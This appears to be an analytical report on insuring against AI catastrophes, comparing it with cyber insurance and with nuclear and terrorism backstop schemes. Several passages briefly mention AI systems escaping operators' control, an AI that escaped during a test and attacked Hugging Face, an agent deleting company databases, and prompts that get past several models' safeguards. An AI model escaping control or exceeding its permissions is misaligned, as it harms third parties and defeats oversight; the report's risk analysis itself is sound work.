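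The main published cyber scenario, which Lloyd's (2023) developed with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, is an attack on a major financial payments system that disrupts business worldwide. The estimated loss in global output over five years ranges from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion across three levels of severity. The probability-weighted average is $3.5 trillion, including $1.1 trillion for the United States.

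Lloyd's puts the chance of the mildest version at 3.32% over five years and of the most severe at 0.12%. It also calls the mildest a "1 in 30-year" event, but a 3.32% chance over five years implies one event in about 150 years. The probabilities are best read as rough assumptions. They date from 2023, before models could find software flaws as well as Mythos can.

Very little of that $3.5 trillion would become insurance claims. Shops that lost card sales usually could not sue whoever caused the outage, so liability insurers would owe them nothing. A shop's own cyber policy might cover some of the loss. Worldwide spending on cyber insurance was just over $9 billion in the year before Lloyd's published the scenario, and nearly $15 billion in 2024, according to NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025).

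CyberCube's own model gives smaller numbers because it covers insurers' results, not the whole economy. After Anthropic unveiled Mythos, CyberCube estimated a 10% chance of a year in which cyber insurers' claims, as a share of premiums, are 20 percentage points higher than planned, and a chance in the low single digits that they are 30 points higher. On $15 billion of premiums, 30 points is $4.5 billion in extra claims. CyberCube says Mythos is a good reason to review these assumptions, so the true chances may be higher.

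Modelling of AI catastrophes is less advanced. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues were still urging modelling firms to start producing AI scenarios with loss estimates. Two months later, CyberCube released the framework by Laux and colleagues. It sorts AI events into six families, including wrong answers, bad automated decisions, physical harm and failures in the AI supply chain, so that insurers can work out which policies each would affect.

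Trout and colleagues did not model their worst case, in which a $100 billion disaster costs several trillion dollars of output. They argue for it by analogy with cyber scenarios and with the aftermath of September 11, when frightened consumers spent less.

Their historical figures support a much smaller multiple. In 2026 dollars, they put the lives and property lost on September 11 at about $56 billion, and all the economic losses, including lost output, at about $150 billion, less than three times the direct damage. For Covid-19 in the United States, they cite health losses of over $10 trillion and a total of about $20 trillion, roughly twice as much. If "several trillion" means $3 trillion, their AI disaster would cost 30 times its direct damage.

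A higher multiple is possible, because the American economy depends heavily on AI investment and a disaster could frighten investors as well as consumers. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that spending on AI infrastructure added over one percentage point to American growth in 2025. But AI shares could also fall without any accident, so insurance against AI harms would address only part of this danger.

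### The losses beside insurers' capital

Natural disasters are the best test of how much private insurers can absorb. They cost insurers $107 billion in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control*, and an average of $127 billion a year over the previous decade. The costliest event on record, Hurricane Katrina in 2005, cost insurers about $65 billion at the time, or roughly $100 billion in today's money. The broker Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers held about $715 billion in capital at the end of 2024, and primary insurers also hold substantial capital.

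An AI disaster with $100 billion of damage, all of it insured, would therefore cost insurers about as much as Katrina did, and less than an average year of natural disasters. Insurers as a group could pay that much. But they can afford hurricanes because a hurricane in Florida does not make an earthquake in Japan more likely, and because they have spent decades charging property owners around the world for such risks. They have collected very little in premiums for AI.

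The $715 billion also covers hurricanes, earthquakes and many other risks. If reinsurers were willing to lose 5% of it in a single AI event, they could contribute about $36 billion. This is close to the most that Trout and colleagues expect private markets to handle, which they put in the low tens of billions in one passage and at $50 billion in another.

Primary insurers cannot assume that reinsurers would pay most of a large loss. Guy Carpenter's *Reinsurers’ lower share of catastrophe losses* (2026) estimates that reinsurers paid 24% of insured catastrophe losses in 2019 but 13% in 2025. One reason is that losses must now reach a higher threshold before reinsurers start paying.

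The wording of a reinsurance contract could matter as much as the amount of capital. Suppose a primary insurer has 2,700 claims of $1 million each from one faulty model, and its reinsurer covers losses above $50 million per event. If the contract treats the faulty model as one event, the reinsurer owes $2.65 billion, up to its limit. If it treats each customer's loss as a separate event, no claim reaches $50 million and the reinsurer owes nothing. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to specify in their AI policies what makes separate losses count as one.

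### Biological attacks, infrastructure collapse and loss of control

Nobody has recorded an AI catastrophe of this size, so the estimates come from other disasters or from experts' opinions.

| Catastrophe | Closest estimate | What it measures | Basis | Likely size band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage of a widely used service | About $15 billion (CrowdStrike) | Damage to businesses | Estimated after the event | Market-scale |
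| Attack on a global payments system | $2.2–16 trillion | World output lost over five years | Modelled as a cyberattack | Societal-scale |
| Biological attack that starts a pandemic | $7.3–41.7 trillion | World output lost over five years | Modelled as a pandemic | Societal-scale |
| AI disaster followed by a slowdown | $100 billion, then several trillion | Direct damage, then US output lost over five years | Asserted by analogy | Societal-scale |
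| Loss of control over an AI system | None from Trout and colleagues | | Asserted from expert warnings | Societal-scale or beyond any payment |

The pandemic figures come from Lloyd's (2024), which modelled a hypothetical human pandemic without assuming that AI was involved. The figures help estimate what a successful biological attack might cost, but not how much AI raises the chance of one. A failed or contained attack would cost far less and might stay within the market-scale band.

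A pandemic would also affect insurers unevenly. Life insurers would generally have to pay for deaths regardless of who or what caused them. Closed shops and restaurants would collect little because of virus exclusions, and the AI developer's liability insurers would pay no more than their policy limits.

Infrastructure failures are harder to place in one band because they vary so much in length. A power cut lasting a few hours might cost less than the CrowdStrike outage, while a region without electricity for weeks could suffer deaths, spoiled food and ruined equipment. Laux and colleagues list misdirected critical infrastructure among AI's physical dangers.

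The loss-of-control scenario has the weakest numerical basis, because it rests on experts' warnings that an advanced AI system could escape its operators and pursue its own goals. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against human extinction, the most extreme outcome. A partial loss of control, such as the one behind the Hugging Face intrusion, could still produce ordinary insurance claims.

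### Whether the danger of correlated losses is overstated

Businesses that use the same model may use it for very different work, so a fault may harm only some of them. A fault that makes a model approve dangerous prescriptions will not harm a law firm that uses it to summarise contracts. Suppose a provider serves 2,700 of the 10,000 customers in the example pool, but the fault affects only one in 20 of those 2,700 because of how they use the model. The insurer would then face 135 extra claims, costing $135 million. A well-capitalised insurer would have a bad year but could survive it.

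Trout and colleagues generally consider accumulation a serious threat, but they mention several facts that support this more hopeful view. Each provider runs several families of models, which fail in different ways. Most companies that build AI applications keep a backup with another provider. Companies also replace much of the technology every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to harm people than asbestos did.

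These protections work best against outages. A pharmacy chain will switch to its backup when its main model stops responding, but it has no reason to switch if the model is approving the wrong drugs and nobody has noticed. If thousands of businesses switched at once, the backup provider might struggle with the extra demand. Several providers' models can also share a weakness, so that the same prompt gets past the safeguards of each. Researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind, though none has yet caused a major loss.

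That record is encouraging but short. The example pool with a one-in-1,000 chance of a shared fault would probably also have gone several years without one.

Low limits protect insurers more dependably. An insurer cannot lose more than the sum of the limits it has sold, and specialist AI policies pay at most tens of millions of dollars per customer. But 10,000 policies with limits of $1 million each could still expose an insurer to $10 billion in losses. With silent cover, an insurer can add up the limits on its policies but does not know how many of those policies one faulty model could trigger.

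Insurers can also exclude losses that begin with a failure at a model provider, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now. This would remove much of the correlation between losses, provided insurers could prove where a failure began. After a harmful prescription, the chain might blame the model, and the insurer might have to show whether the fault lay in the model, the vendor's software or the chain's own settings. Trout and colleagues consider such an exclusion effectively unenforceable unless customers keep detailed records of what their AI systems did.

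If the exclusion did work, each chain would bear its own loss, less whatever it could recover from its vendor, up to the liability cap. Many injured patients would then have to rely on their pharmacy's assets or sue the model's developer directly.

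## Whether the market will mature as cyber insurance did

Optimists about AI insurance expect it to develop as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurers also faced the risk that one fault could affect thousands of customers, and they still built a market worth billions of dollars a year.

### How cyber insurance grew

Banks could buy insurance against computer crime in the late 1970s, but it mainly covered crimes by outsiders who gained physical access to a machine. In *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, Majuca, Yurcik and Kesan trace the first policies against internet hackers to 1998. The earliest seller they found, a security company, offered its customers up to $20,000 per incident and $250,000 a year. Most early policies paid only for the customer's own losses. In 2000 the insurer AIG offered up to $25 million of cover, including for third parties' claims over libel, privacy and errors.

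Businesses had also tried to claim for lost data on their ordinary policies, which covered damage to "tangible" property. Judges disagreed about whether data was tangible. A Minnesota court decided in 1991 that a computer tape and its data were, while a federal court in Florida decided in 1997 that the serial numbers of mobile phones were not. ISO then gave businesses more reason to buy cyber policies. In 2001 it changed its standard general liability form so that electronic data no longer counted as tangible property, and in 2014 it introduced exclusions for data breaches.

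New laws created demand for cyber insurance too. In 2002 California passed a law requiring companies to report breaches of residents' personal information. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that people who learned of a breach could sue, so insurers began covering the legal costs. It cites a 2015 survey in which the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people. Large breaches also showed companies how much coverage they might need. After thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in 2013, the company reported costs of $292 million, of which insurers paid $90 million.

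Worldwide cyber insurance premiums reached $15.3 billion in 2024, twice the 2020 figure, according to *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a paper by staff of the Bank for International Settlements and the international association of insurance supervisors. Part of that growth came from higher prices, as insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums after ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020. Prices have since fallen. In the United States, total premiums grew by nearly 11% in 2025 while the number of policies grew by about 34%, according to Fitch figures in *Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* (2026), so the average premium per policy fell by about a sixth.

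Silent cover has been slow to disappear. In July 2019 Lloyd's of London ordered its insurers to state in every policy whether it covered cyber losses, but when British regulators tested insurers against three large cyber scenarios in 2022, silent policies accounted for about 7% of the losses. Currat and colleagues also report that half of Bermuda's insurance groups still have some silent exposure.

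| Step | Cyber insurance | AI insurance |
|---|---|---|
| First specialist policy | 1998 | 2018 |
| High limit in the early market | $25 million in 2000 | $50 million in 2026 |
| Standard general liability wording becomes narrower | 2001 | January 2026 |
| Order to end silent cover | July 2019 | Only a proposal so far |
| Yearly premiums | $15.3 billion in 2024 | Unknown |

By these measures, AI insurance is about where cyber insurance was in 2001. The two markets' coverage limits are closer than they look, because $25 million in 2000 would be worth nearly $50 million today. Trout and colleagues want regulators or Lloyd's to set a date for ending silent AI cover. Cyber insurance took 18 years to reach that step, and a set date could get AI insurance there sooner.

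### The case for optimism

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that fears about insuring AI liability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They argue that existing liability policies already cover AI without mentioning it, and that the few policies written expressly for AI resemble early cyber insurance. Insurers have covered other new liabilities as they appeared, and Abraham and Sharkey think courts should expect them to do so again. On this view, a judge should not excuse a chatbot developer from liability merely because few insurers sell the right policy today.

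They also recommend dealing with AI liability one category at a time. For example, a court could make a vendor pay for a patient's organ damage without making it liable for every shop's lost sales after an outage. Insurers could then price the injury claims without also taking on the almost unlimited economic ones.

The history of cyber insurance supports those who expect the AI insurance market to mature. In 1998 insurers had hardly any claims data, and courts disagreed about whether data was property. Criminals caused the losses and changed tactics whenever their victims improved their defences. A cautious insurer could have called the risk uninsurable, yet the market grew. When ransomware showed that the early prices were too low, insurers charged more, demanded better security and kept selling.

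Abraham and Sharkey overstate the size of the cyber insurance market. They describe it as a $16.6 billion business "in the U.S. alone", but that looks like a worldwide figure. Currat and colleagues put the worldwide market at $15.3 billion in 2024, with about two-thirds of it in North America. The error barely affects their argument, since a North American market of about $10 billion is still a success.

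### Speed, shared failures and the size of losses

CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. If AI insurance takes as long, counting from Munich Re's first AI policy, it will mature in about 2038. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions by 2030, but only if they build shared databases, standards and loss models.

Cyber insurers could also learn quickly from their mistakes. A company locked out of its computers by ransomware knows at once and claims soon afterwards. Most policies last a year, so its insurer can raise the price at the next renewal. Claims for injuries caused by AI may take years to arrive and settle, and by then the model will have changed.

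AI is also harder than cyber to separate from other risks. Bill Pieroni, who leads strategy and growth for the insurance software and services business of the IT company DXC, expects silent AI to be "much more profound than silent cyber" because insurers could isolate cyber risk, according to Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI*. A hack is a distinct event, so an insurer can cover it in a separate policy. A doctor's use of AI is part of treating patients, so excluding AI could remove much of the malpractice cover the doctor needs.

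Abraham and Sharkey have a good answer to this, because their argument does not require a separate AI market. A malpractice insurer can price AI mistakes along with other medical mistakes. But if a dozen kinds of policy each cover some AI risk, the teams responsible for them may all miss how much the insurer would lose in total from one faulty model. Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers will have fewer chances to build expertise in AI if AI insurance never becomes a separate product.

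Cyber insurance grew despite failures that hit many policyholders at once, but insurers responded to those failures with limits and exclusions. This precedent suggests that AI insurers will do the same.

The comparison with cyber insurance is least reassuring on size. The whole cyber market collected about $15 billion in premiums in 2024, which would not cover a single $20 billion liability. Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance covers only about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents. They put those losses at $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion a year, so the 2024 premiums would have covered 1.5% of the lower figure and about 0.15% of the higher one.

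Currat and colleagues find that weak demand, especially among small firms, contributes more to this gap than limited supply. So even a large, competitive AI insurance market could leave most losses uninsured because businesses choose not to buy coverage.

### What a mature cyber policy leaves out

Cyber insurers have converged on covering data breaches, ransomware, human error and system malfunctions. They have also converged on several exclusions, which would matter in an AI catastrophe.

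| Loss | Usual treatment in a cyber policy | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| War, or an attack by a hostile state | Excluded | A government uses a stolen model against hospitals |
| Failure of the power grid or undersea cables | Often excluded | An agent shuts down a regional grid |
| Failure of a supplier's systems | Cover often limited to named suppliers | A model provider goes offline |
| Injury or physical damage | Generally excluded and left to other policies | A model approves dangerous prescriptions |

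Many property insurers now exclude cyber losses, while cyber insurers exclude physical damage, so a hacker who wrecks a factory's machinery could cause a loss that neither policy covers. Some insurers have started selling "cyber physical damage" policies to fill that gap, and at least one sells cover for cyber war. Insurers in a mature market can therefore sell separate cover for some of what they exclude, though these policies remain specialist products.

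### NotPetya and *Merck v. ACE*

NotPetya, the malware that cost insurers more than $3 billion, led to the best-known dispute over one of these exclusions. It spread from Ukraine in June 2017 through an update to a tax-accounting program. About 85% of the insured losses fell under property policies that did not mention cyberattacks, according to Currat and colleagues.

The drug company Merck lost the use of about 40,000 computers in the NotPetya cyberattack and claimed $1.4 billion. It had $1.75 billion of property insurance above a $150 million deductible, and its policies covered corrupted data. ACE American and other insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government, and the American and British governments had publicly blamed the Russian military for the attack.

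A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021, noting that insurers had known for years that states carried out cyberattacks but had left the old wording unchanged. An appeals court agreed in May 2023. It held that the exclusion required military action to be involved, so it did not apply to an attack that spread through civilian accounting software to a drug company far from the conflict. About $700 million was still in dispute by then. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack.

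Silent cover helped Merck, but other companies probably could not rely on it today. After telling insurers to be clear about cyber cover, Lloyd's told them to exclude some state-backed attacks from their cyber policies, including attacks outside a war. If NotPetya happened again, Merck's property insurers would probably refuse the claim under a cyber exclusion, leaving Merck to claim on its cyber policy. Payment would then depend on which version of the new war exclusion that policy contained. NotPetya badly disrupted Ukrainian ministries and banks, which could trigger the exclusion, but one of the standard versions still covers bystanders' computers outside the country under attack. Currat and colleagues note that courts may not yet have tested the new wording.

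A war exclusion would not apply to an attack by an AI system that escaped during a test, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, because no state ordered the attack. AI insurers worried about such events will have to write different exclusions, and customers may face years of litigation over what those exclusions mean.

An insurance market can therefore mature commercially without covering catastrophes adequately. Cyber insurance matured partly because insurers excluded the worst events, which made it safer to sell cover for everything else. Even if Abraham and Sharkey are right that AI insurance will thrive, it might pay almost nothing to the victims of a societal-scale disaster.

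### What cyber insurers failed to do

Insurance could still make catastrophes less likely. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would collect claims data, learn which security measures worked and reward customers who adopted them, much as fire insurers reward customers who install sprinklers.

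Schwarcz and Wolff argue that cyber insurance helped companies pay for incidents and limit their legal liability but did little to improve their security. Their evidence is mainly historical and includes the breach reporting laws, the 2012 meeting, the questionnaires insurers use and the ransomware losses that surprised insurers.

Cyber insurers had too little data because companies did not have to report most attacks. The insurers' own claims files also had gaps. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), a second article by Schwarcz and Wolff, explains that the lawyers overseeing an investigation sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because plaintiffs suing the insured company might obtain the record. This kept insurers from learning what had gone wrong in those cases.

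Insurers also struggled to judge a customer's security. They relied on long questionnaires, which could show that a company used multi-factor authentication but not that some old accounts lacked it. A proper inspection costs money and annoys the customer, who can go to a less demanding insurer. Most insurers therefore based their prices on a company's revenue and industry, according to Schwarcz and Wolff.

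Suppose the pharmacy chain has a 2% chance each year of an $11 million loss, of which it would bear the first $1 million and its insurer the other $10 million. Better checks costing $50,000 a year would halve that chance.

| Insurance | Yearly saving to the chain from better checks | Worth $50,000 to the chain? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $110,000 | Yes |
| Premium reflects the customer's checks | $110,000 | Yes |
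| Premium depends only on revenue and industry | $10,000 | No |

With the last kind of premium, the chain pays for the checks but the insurer gets most of the benefit. Patients would be safer if the chain had no insurance, as long as it could afford to compensate them.

Other evidence qualifies this account. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) draws on interviews with underwriters and American regulatory filings, and finds that premiums do depend on a customer's security, though insurers often rely on what customers report about themselves. It also models when an insurer should audit those reports after a claim. The threat of losing cover might keep customers honest, but the audit comes too late to prevent the attack. *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020), also based on interviews, supports Schwarcz and Wolff on competition. It suggests that insurers sometimes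 put winning business ahead of the best underwriting decision, though they may also require protective measures.

Currat and colleagues report that since the ransomware losses, insurers have tightened their requirements for authentication, monitoring and network design, and that many now scan customers' systems from outside. They say better security at insured companies has helped hold down the number of claims. Anjali Nagrani of CyberCube likewise told Cybersecurity Dive that insurers now pay more attention to security controls. This doesn't prove that insurance caused the improvement, because companies also feared ransomware and faced stricter regulators. But Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism probably fits the 2010s better than the 2020s.

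Verification is the remaining weakness. CSIS, which is more sympathetic to insurance, says the cyber insurance market matured without giving underwriters the means to "discipline risk rather than merely price it".

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do worse than cyber insurers, because experts do not agree on how to make AI systems safe and most insurers employ few people who could assess them. They make exceptions for self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and common enough to study, and for guarantees of a model's performance on a narrow task. For most other AI risks, they want the government to require incident reports, audits and tests before harm occurs. They concede that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers. This weakens their case for mandatory safeguards, since nobody yet knows which ones to require, but not their case for mandatory reporting.

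### When insurers reduce harm

Trout replied to them in an article for the Institute for Law & AI, arguing for "engagement and intervention" instead of blind optimism. He states that his employer, AIUC, did not fund his research.

His full argument, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, starts with how careful a company would be without insurance. Ideally, liability would make a company spend on safety until the next dollar prevented less than a dollar of harm. In practice, companies often stop sooner. They may be unable to pay for a disaster, expect a government rescue, fear losing a race with competitors or be overconfident. In these cases, an insurer could improve safety.

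Insurance then pushes in two directions. It weakens the company's reason to be careful, and this moral hazard grows with the amount of cover. The insurer can push back by inspecting the company, pricing its policy according to risk, refusing to cover dangerous practices or paying for safety research. Some insurers have even lobbied for stricter regulation of their customers. In simple form:

*net effect on care = effect of the insurer's efforts − moral hazard*

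Suppose a developer should spend $300 million a year on safety but spends only $100 million. Buying insurance tempts it to cut that to $80 million, but the insurer requires measures that raise it to $150 million, so insurance increases safety spending by $50 million. If the developer had already been spending $300 million, the insurer could have done little except undo the moral hazard.

Trout concludes that insurance can help most with catastrophes that hurt third parties, because competition for customers already pushes developers to fix everyday errors.

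Trout disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff less than the titles of their papers imply. The two sceptics describe what insurers did while competing for customers in a young market with poor data, whereas Trout asks what insurers could do under better conditions. A bad record in cyber insurance is a reason to examine those conditions closely, but it does not show that they can never exist.

### Electrical goods and anaesthetics

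Supporters of insurance cite appealing precedents. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist cite Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia, where fire insurance rewarded safer building. Underwriters Laboratories is a closer parallel because electricity was a new technology when insurers founded it. Fire insurers had good reason to pay for its tests, since they would otherwise have had to pay for fires caused by bad wiring. Sharing one laboratory also meant that insurers didn't each have to test the same lamp, and that none could win customers by accepting a weaker test.

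Anaesthesia provides better evidence about learning from claims. In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project, and malpractice insurers gave it access to their files on finished cases. The doctors who reviewed them found that breathing problems accounted for the largest group of serious injuries, and judged that better monitoring could have prevented many of these. The society adopted national monitoring standards in 1986, and devices that measure a patient's oxygen and carbon dioxide became routine.

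A widely quoted estimate is that deaths from anaesthesia fell from about one in 5,000 operations in the early 1980s to about one in 200,000 by the late 1990s. Not all of that fall was due to the project, because drugs, equipment and training improved over the same period, and some hospitals had adopted monitoring standards before the project published its main findings. Doctors did the analysis themselves, so the case is stronger evidence for sharing claims records than for relying on insurers' prices.

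In both cases, many similar accidents had causes that specialists could identify, and a good fix kept working. The same may be true of everyday failures of AI agents. If insurers collected a thousand cases like the deleted databases at PocketOS, they could probably work out which permissions an agent should never have. They cannot learn about a loss of control this way, because they have no collection of such disasters to study.

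The best historical examples supporting Trout's theory come from frequent accidents, where insurers learn fastest, but he expects insurance to help most with rare catastrophes. For those, he has to rely more on economic theory and a few unusual precedents such as nuclear power.

### Which of Trout's conditions hold for frontier AI

Trout finds plenty of room for insurers to improve safety at frontier developers. The conditions that would let them do so are mostly missing.

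| Condition | Does it hold in late 2026? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers take too little care on their own | Probably | They race for customers, and rivals share the benefits of their safety research |
| The main danger is a catastrophe that hurts outsiders | Yes, for escaped agents and some misuse | Customers already punish many everyday errors |
| Insurance covers catastrophes | Barely | Limits are far below the possible losses |
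| A specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, covers the main developers | No | Most specialist sellers insure businesses that use AI |
| Outside insurers share the loss | Only a little | Developers would pay most of a large loss themselves, and some have considered captives |
| The law directs liability to one responsible party | No | Victims may have to choose between developers, vendors and deployers |
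| The risk is stable enough to learn about | No | Models and their uses change faster than claims arrive |

Trout's own analysis supports the first condition the most, but that condition still involves judgement. He cites overconfident founders and the pressure to win market share, and nobody can measure either precisely. Developers have some reason to prevent a disaster at any company, because an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island could damage the whole industry's reputation. But each developer may hope that the others will pay for the necessary research.

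Low limits are the most immediate obstacle. If OpenAI had $300 million of cover and a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion loss, its insurers' expected loss from that event would be $300,000 a year. Halving the probability would save them $150,000 a year, which might not pay for one experienced AI safety researcher. The low limit also keeps moral hazard small, because OpenAI would still owe the other $19.7 billion. Insurance on this scale probably does little to make a frontier developer more or less careful.

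If insurers covered the full $20 billion, halving the risk would save them $10 million a year, enough to employ a team of inspectors. But the developer would no longer bear any of the loss, so weak inspection could leave everyone less safe than before. A competitive market makes weak inspection more likely, because a developer that dislikes one insurer's demands can look for another. Trout therefore favours a single specialist insurer that covers all the main developers. He does not expect one to form without government intervention, and proposes making catastrophe cover compulsory.

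## Mutual insurance, compulsory cover and government backstops for the largest losses

As of late 2026, no government appears to have created a catastrophe scheme for AI. Frontier developers have not formed a mutual insurer, which they would jointly own and whose losses they would share. No country seems to require them to insure against the worst harms their models could cause. Researchers have proposed all three, mostly by adapting schemes for nuclear accidents and terrorism.

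### What exists in late 2026

The Trump administration is relying on existing liability law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing law would work better than new rules. In October a federal task force told developers to "remedy any and all harm" from incidents involving their models, which assumes that developers can afford to.

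Some industry officials have called for a federal liability backstop, Hindustan Times reports. Congress is unlikely to create one soon. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* found little sign in September that lawmakers would pass any federal law overseeing AI models. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would require large frontier developers to hire licensed verifiers, according to CSIS. Some House Democrats have drafted a resolution against rescuing AI companies with public money, Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* reports. The resolution concerns a financial crash rather than an accident, but its supporters might oppose a backstop for similar reasons.

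Compulsory cover exists for one use of AI, self-driving cars, but the rules are meant for single collisions. California requires companies that test these cars to have $5 million of insurance or equivalent funds. A 2018 British law requires the insurer to compensate victims when a car crashes while driving itself, and lets the insurer recover the money from the manufacturer afterwards.

In 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compensation capped at €2 million for deaths and injuries. The European Commission left the insurance requirement out of the AI Liability Directive it proposed in 2022, and has since withdrawn the proposal.

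China has done more to increase the supply of AI insurance. In March 2026, four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology. CSIS says the guidelines name AI as a priority, along with quantum technology, nuclear fusion and several other fields. They call for a national system of risk reserves, with pilot zones around Beijing, in the Yangtze River Delta and in the Greater Bay Area. PICC, a state-controlled insurer, already sells cover for copyright and reputation claims over AI-generated content.

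However, those are ordinary commercial losses. CSIS does not describe any requirement for Chinese developers to buy insurance, or any fixed promise of state money after a disaster. Premiums for technology insurance reportedly grew by about 44% in 2025, but the category includes far more than AI, so the figure is weak evidence of how well Chinese companies could pay for an AI catastrophe.

### How the nuclear scheme works

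Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because electricity companies would not build reactors without protection from ruinous claims. Today, the operator of an American nuclear plant must have $500 million of liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must pay up to $158 million for each of its reactors, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, these payments could total roughly $15 billion. Trout and colleagues give about $13 billion, apparently the figure from before the last inflation adjustment.

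The cover protects anyone who might be liable, including the operator's suppliers. People living near a damaged plant therefore know where compensation will come from without having to work out whether the operator or a valve manufacturer was at fault.

The two layers also set the legal limit on what victims can claim. Above that limit, Congress has promised to review the accident and take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate the public, but it has not set any money aside. The industry's payments replaced the original federal promise of $500 million decades ago. CSIS therefore overstates the government's commitment to commercial power reactors when it writes that the federal government stands behind both private layers, and so do Trout and colleagues when they describe the government as the third layer.

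A liability cap can leave victims without full compensation. In 1978 the US Supreme Court upheld the cap on liability for nuclear accidents, partly because Congress had said it would act if damages exceeded the cap. No accident has tested that assurance. Claims after Three Mile Island stayed well within the first layer of insurance, and reactor owners have never had to contribute to the second.

The Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 caused a much larger nuclear loss. The plant's owner, Tepco, had been required to arrange ¥120 billion of cover, but compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much. Japanese law did not cap Tepco's liability, but paying in full would have bankrupted the company. The government therefore set up a body that advances the money and recovers it over decades from Tepco and other nuclear operators. Victims received far more than the insurance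 could have provided, but only because the state improvised this second scheme after the accident.

### Two ways of backing terrorism insurance

Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA), the US government shares insurers' losses from terrorism. Commercial insurers must offer terrorism cover, which customers may decline. The government starts to pay once the Treasury secretary has certified an attack as terrorism and insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer first bears a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the kinds of insurance the act covers. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses.

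An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $700 million of claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government would pay the other $400 million. Once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes any more. Congress last extended the programme in 2019, until the end of 2027. No Treasury secretary has certified an attack, so the government has paid no claims.

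Trout and colleagues call TRIA "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. "Straight" is a slight overstatement. The government charges insurers nothing in advance, but it must recover some of its payments afterwards, with a 40% markup, through surcharges on commercial insurance policies. However, the surcharge falls on policyholders generally, and an insurer that had covered badly protected buildings would contribute on the same terms as a careful one.

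TRIA could already help pay for some AI disasters. It can apply to cyberattacks, so the Treasury secretary might certify an attack in which terrorists used a model to shut down a power grid. The same shutdown would not qualify if an AI agent caused it after escaping from a test, because the law requires somebody to be trying to coerce the public or influence the government.

Britain created Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombs in the City of London led reinsurers to abandon terrorism cover. Pool Re is a mutual reinsurer whose members are the insurers that sell terrorism cover for commercial property. They pay it premiums and bear the first part of each loss. If Pool Re ran out of money, the Treasury would lend it as much as it needed, and Pool Re would repay the loan from later premiums. It pays the Treasury for this guarantee.

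Pool Re has the best payment record of the three schemes. It has paid more than £600 million in claims, nearly all for IRA bombings in the 1990s, and has never needed a Treasury loan.

| Scheme | Who pays first | Who pays next | Upper limit | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson | The operator's insurers, up to $500 million | All reactor operators, up to about $15 billion | About $15.5 billion, after which Congress decides | About $70 million for Three Mile Island, and nothing from the industry layer |
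| TRIA | Each insurer, up to 20% of its premiums | The government pays 80% and the insurer 20% | $100 billion a year | Nothing |
| Pool Re | Member insurers | Pool Re's own funds, then Treasury loans | None | More than £600 million, and nothing from the Treasury |

These schemes have kept insurance available, but none has yet faced a loss large enough to need government money. Their record is therefore better evidence that a backstop can sustain an insurance market than that it can compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

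### A layered scheme for AI

Trout and colleagues suggest a structure like Price-Anderson's for frontier AI, in which private insurers pay first, the industry pays next and the government covers the rest. CSIS endorses the idea and says their sketch includes roughly $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions.

Both papers come from organisations with an interest in what they recommend. Trout's employer, AIUC, sells AI insurance and could gain business from a scheme built around private cover. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the CSIS paper, promotes the licensed verification of AI systems that the paper recommends. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) also proposes three tiers, but would use the industry pool for recurring smaller losses and federal reinsurance for rare large ones.

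The next table applies the layered structure to two losses, assuming the industry pool holds $20 billion. It compares the result with what would happen today to a developer with $300 million of cover, the highest figure reported for OpenAI.

| Who pays | $30 billion, today | $30 billion, layered | $1 trillion, today | $1 trillion, layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.3 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.5 billion |
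| Industry pool | nothing | $20 billion | nothing | $20 billion |
| Government, by prior commitment | nothing | $9.5 billion | nothing | $979.5 billion |
| Developer, victims or the state, with nothing agreed | $29.7 billion | nothing | $999.7 billion | nothing |

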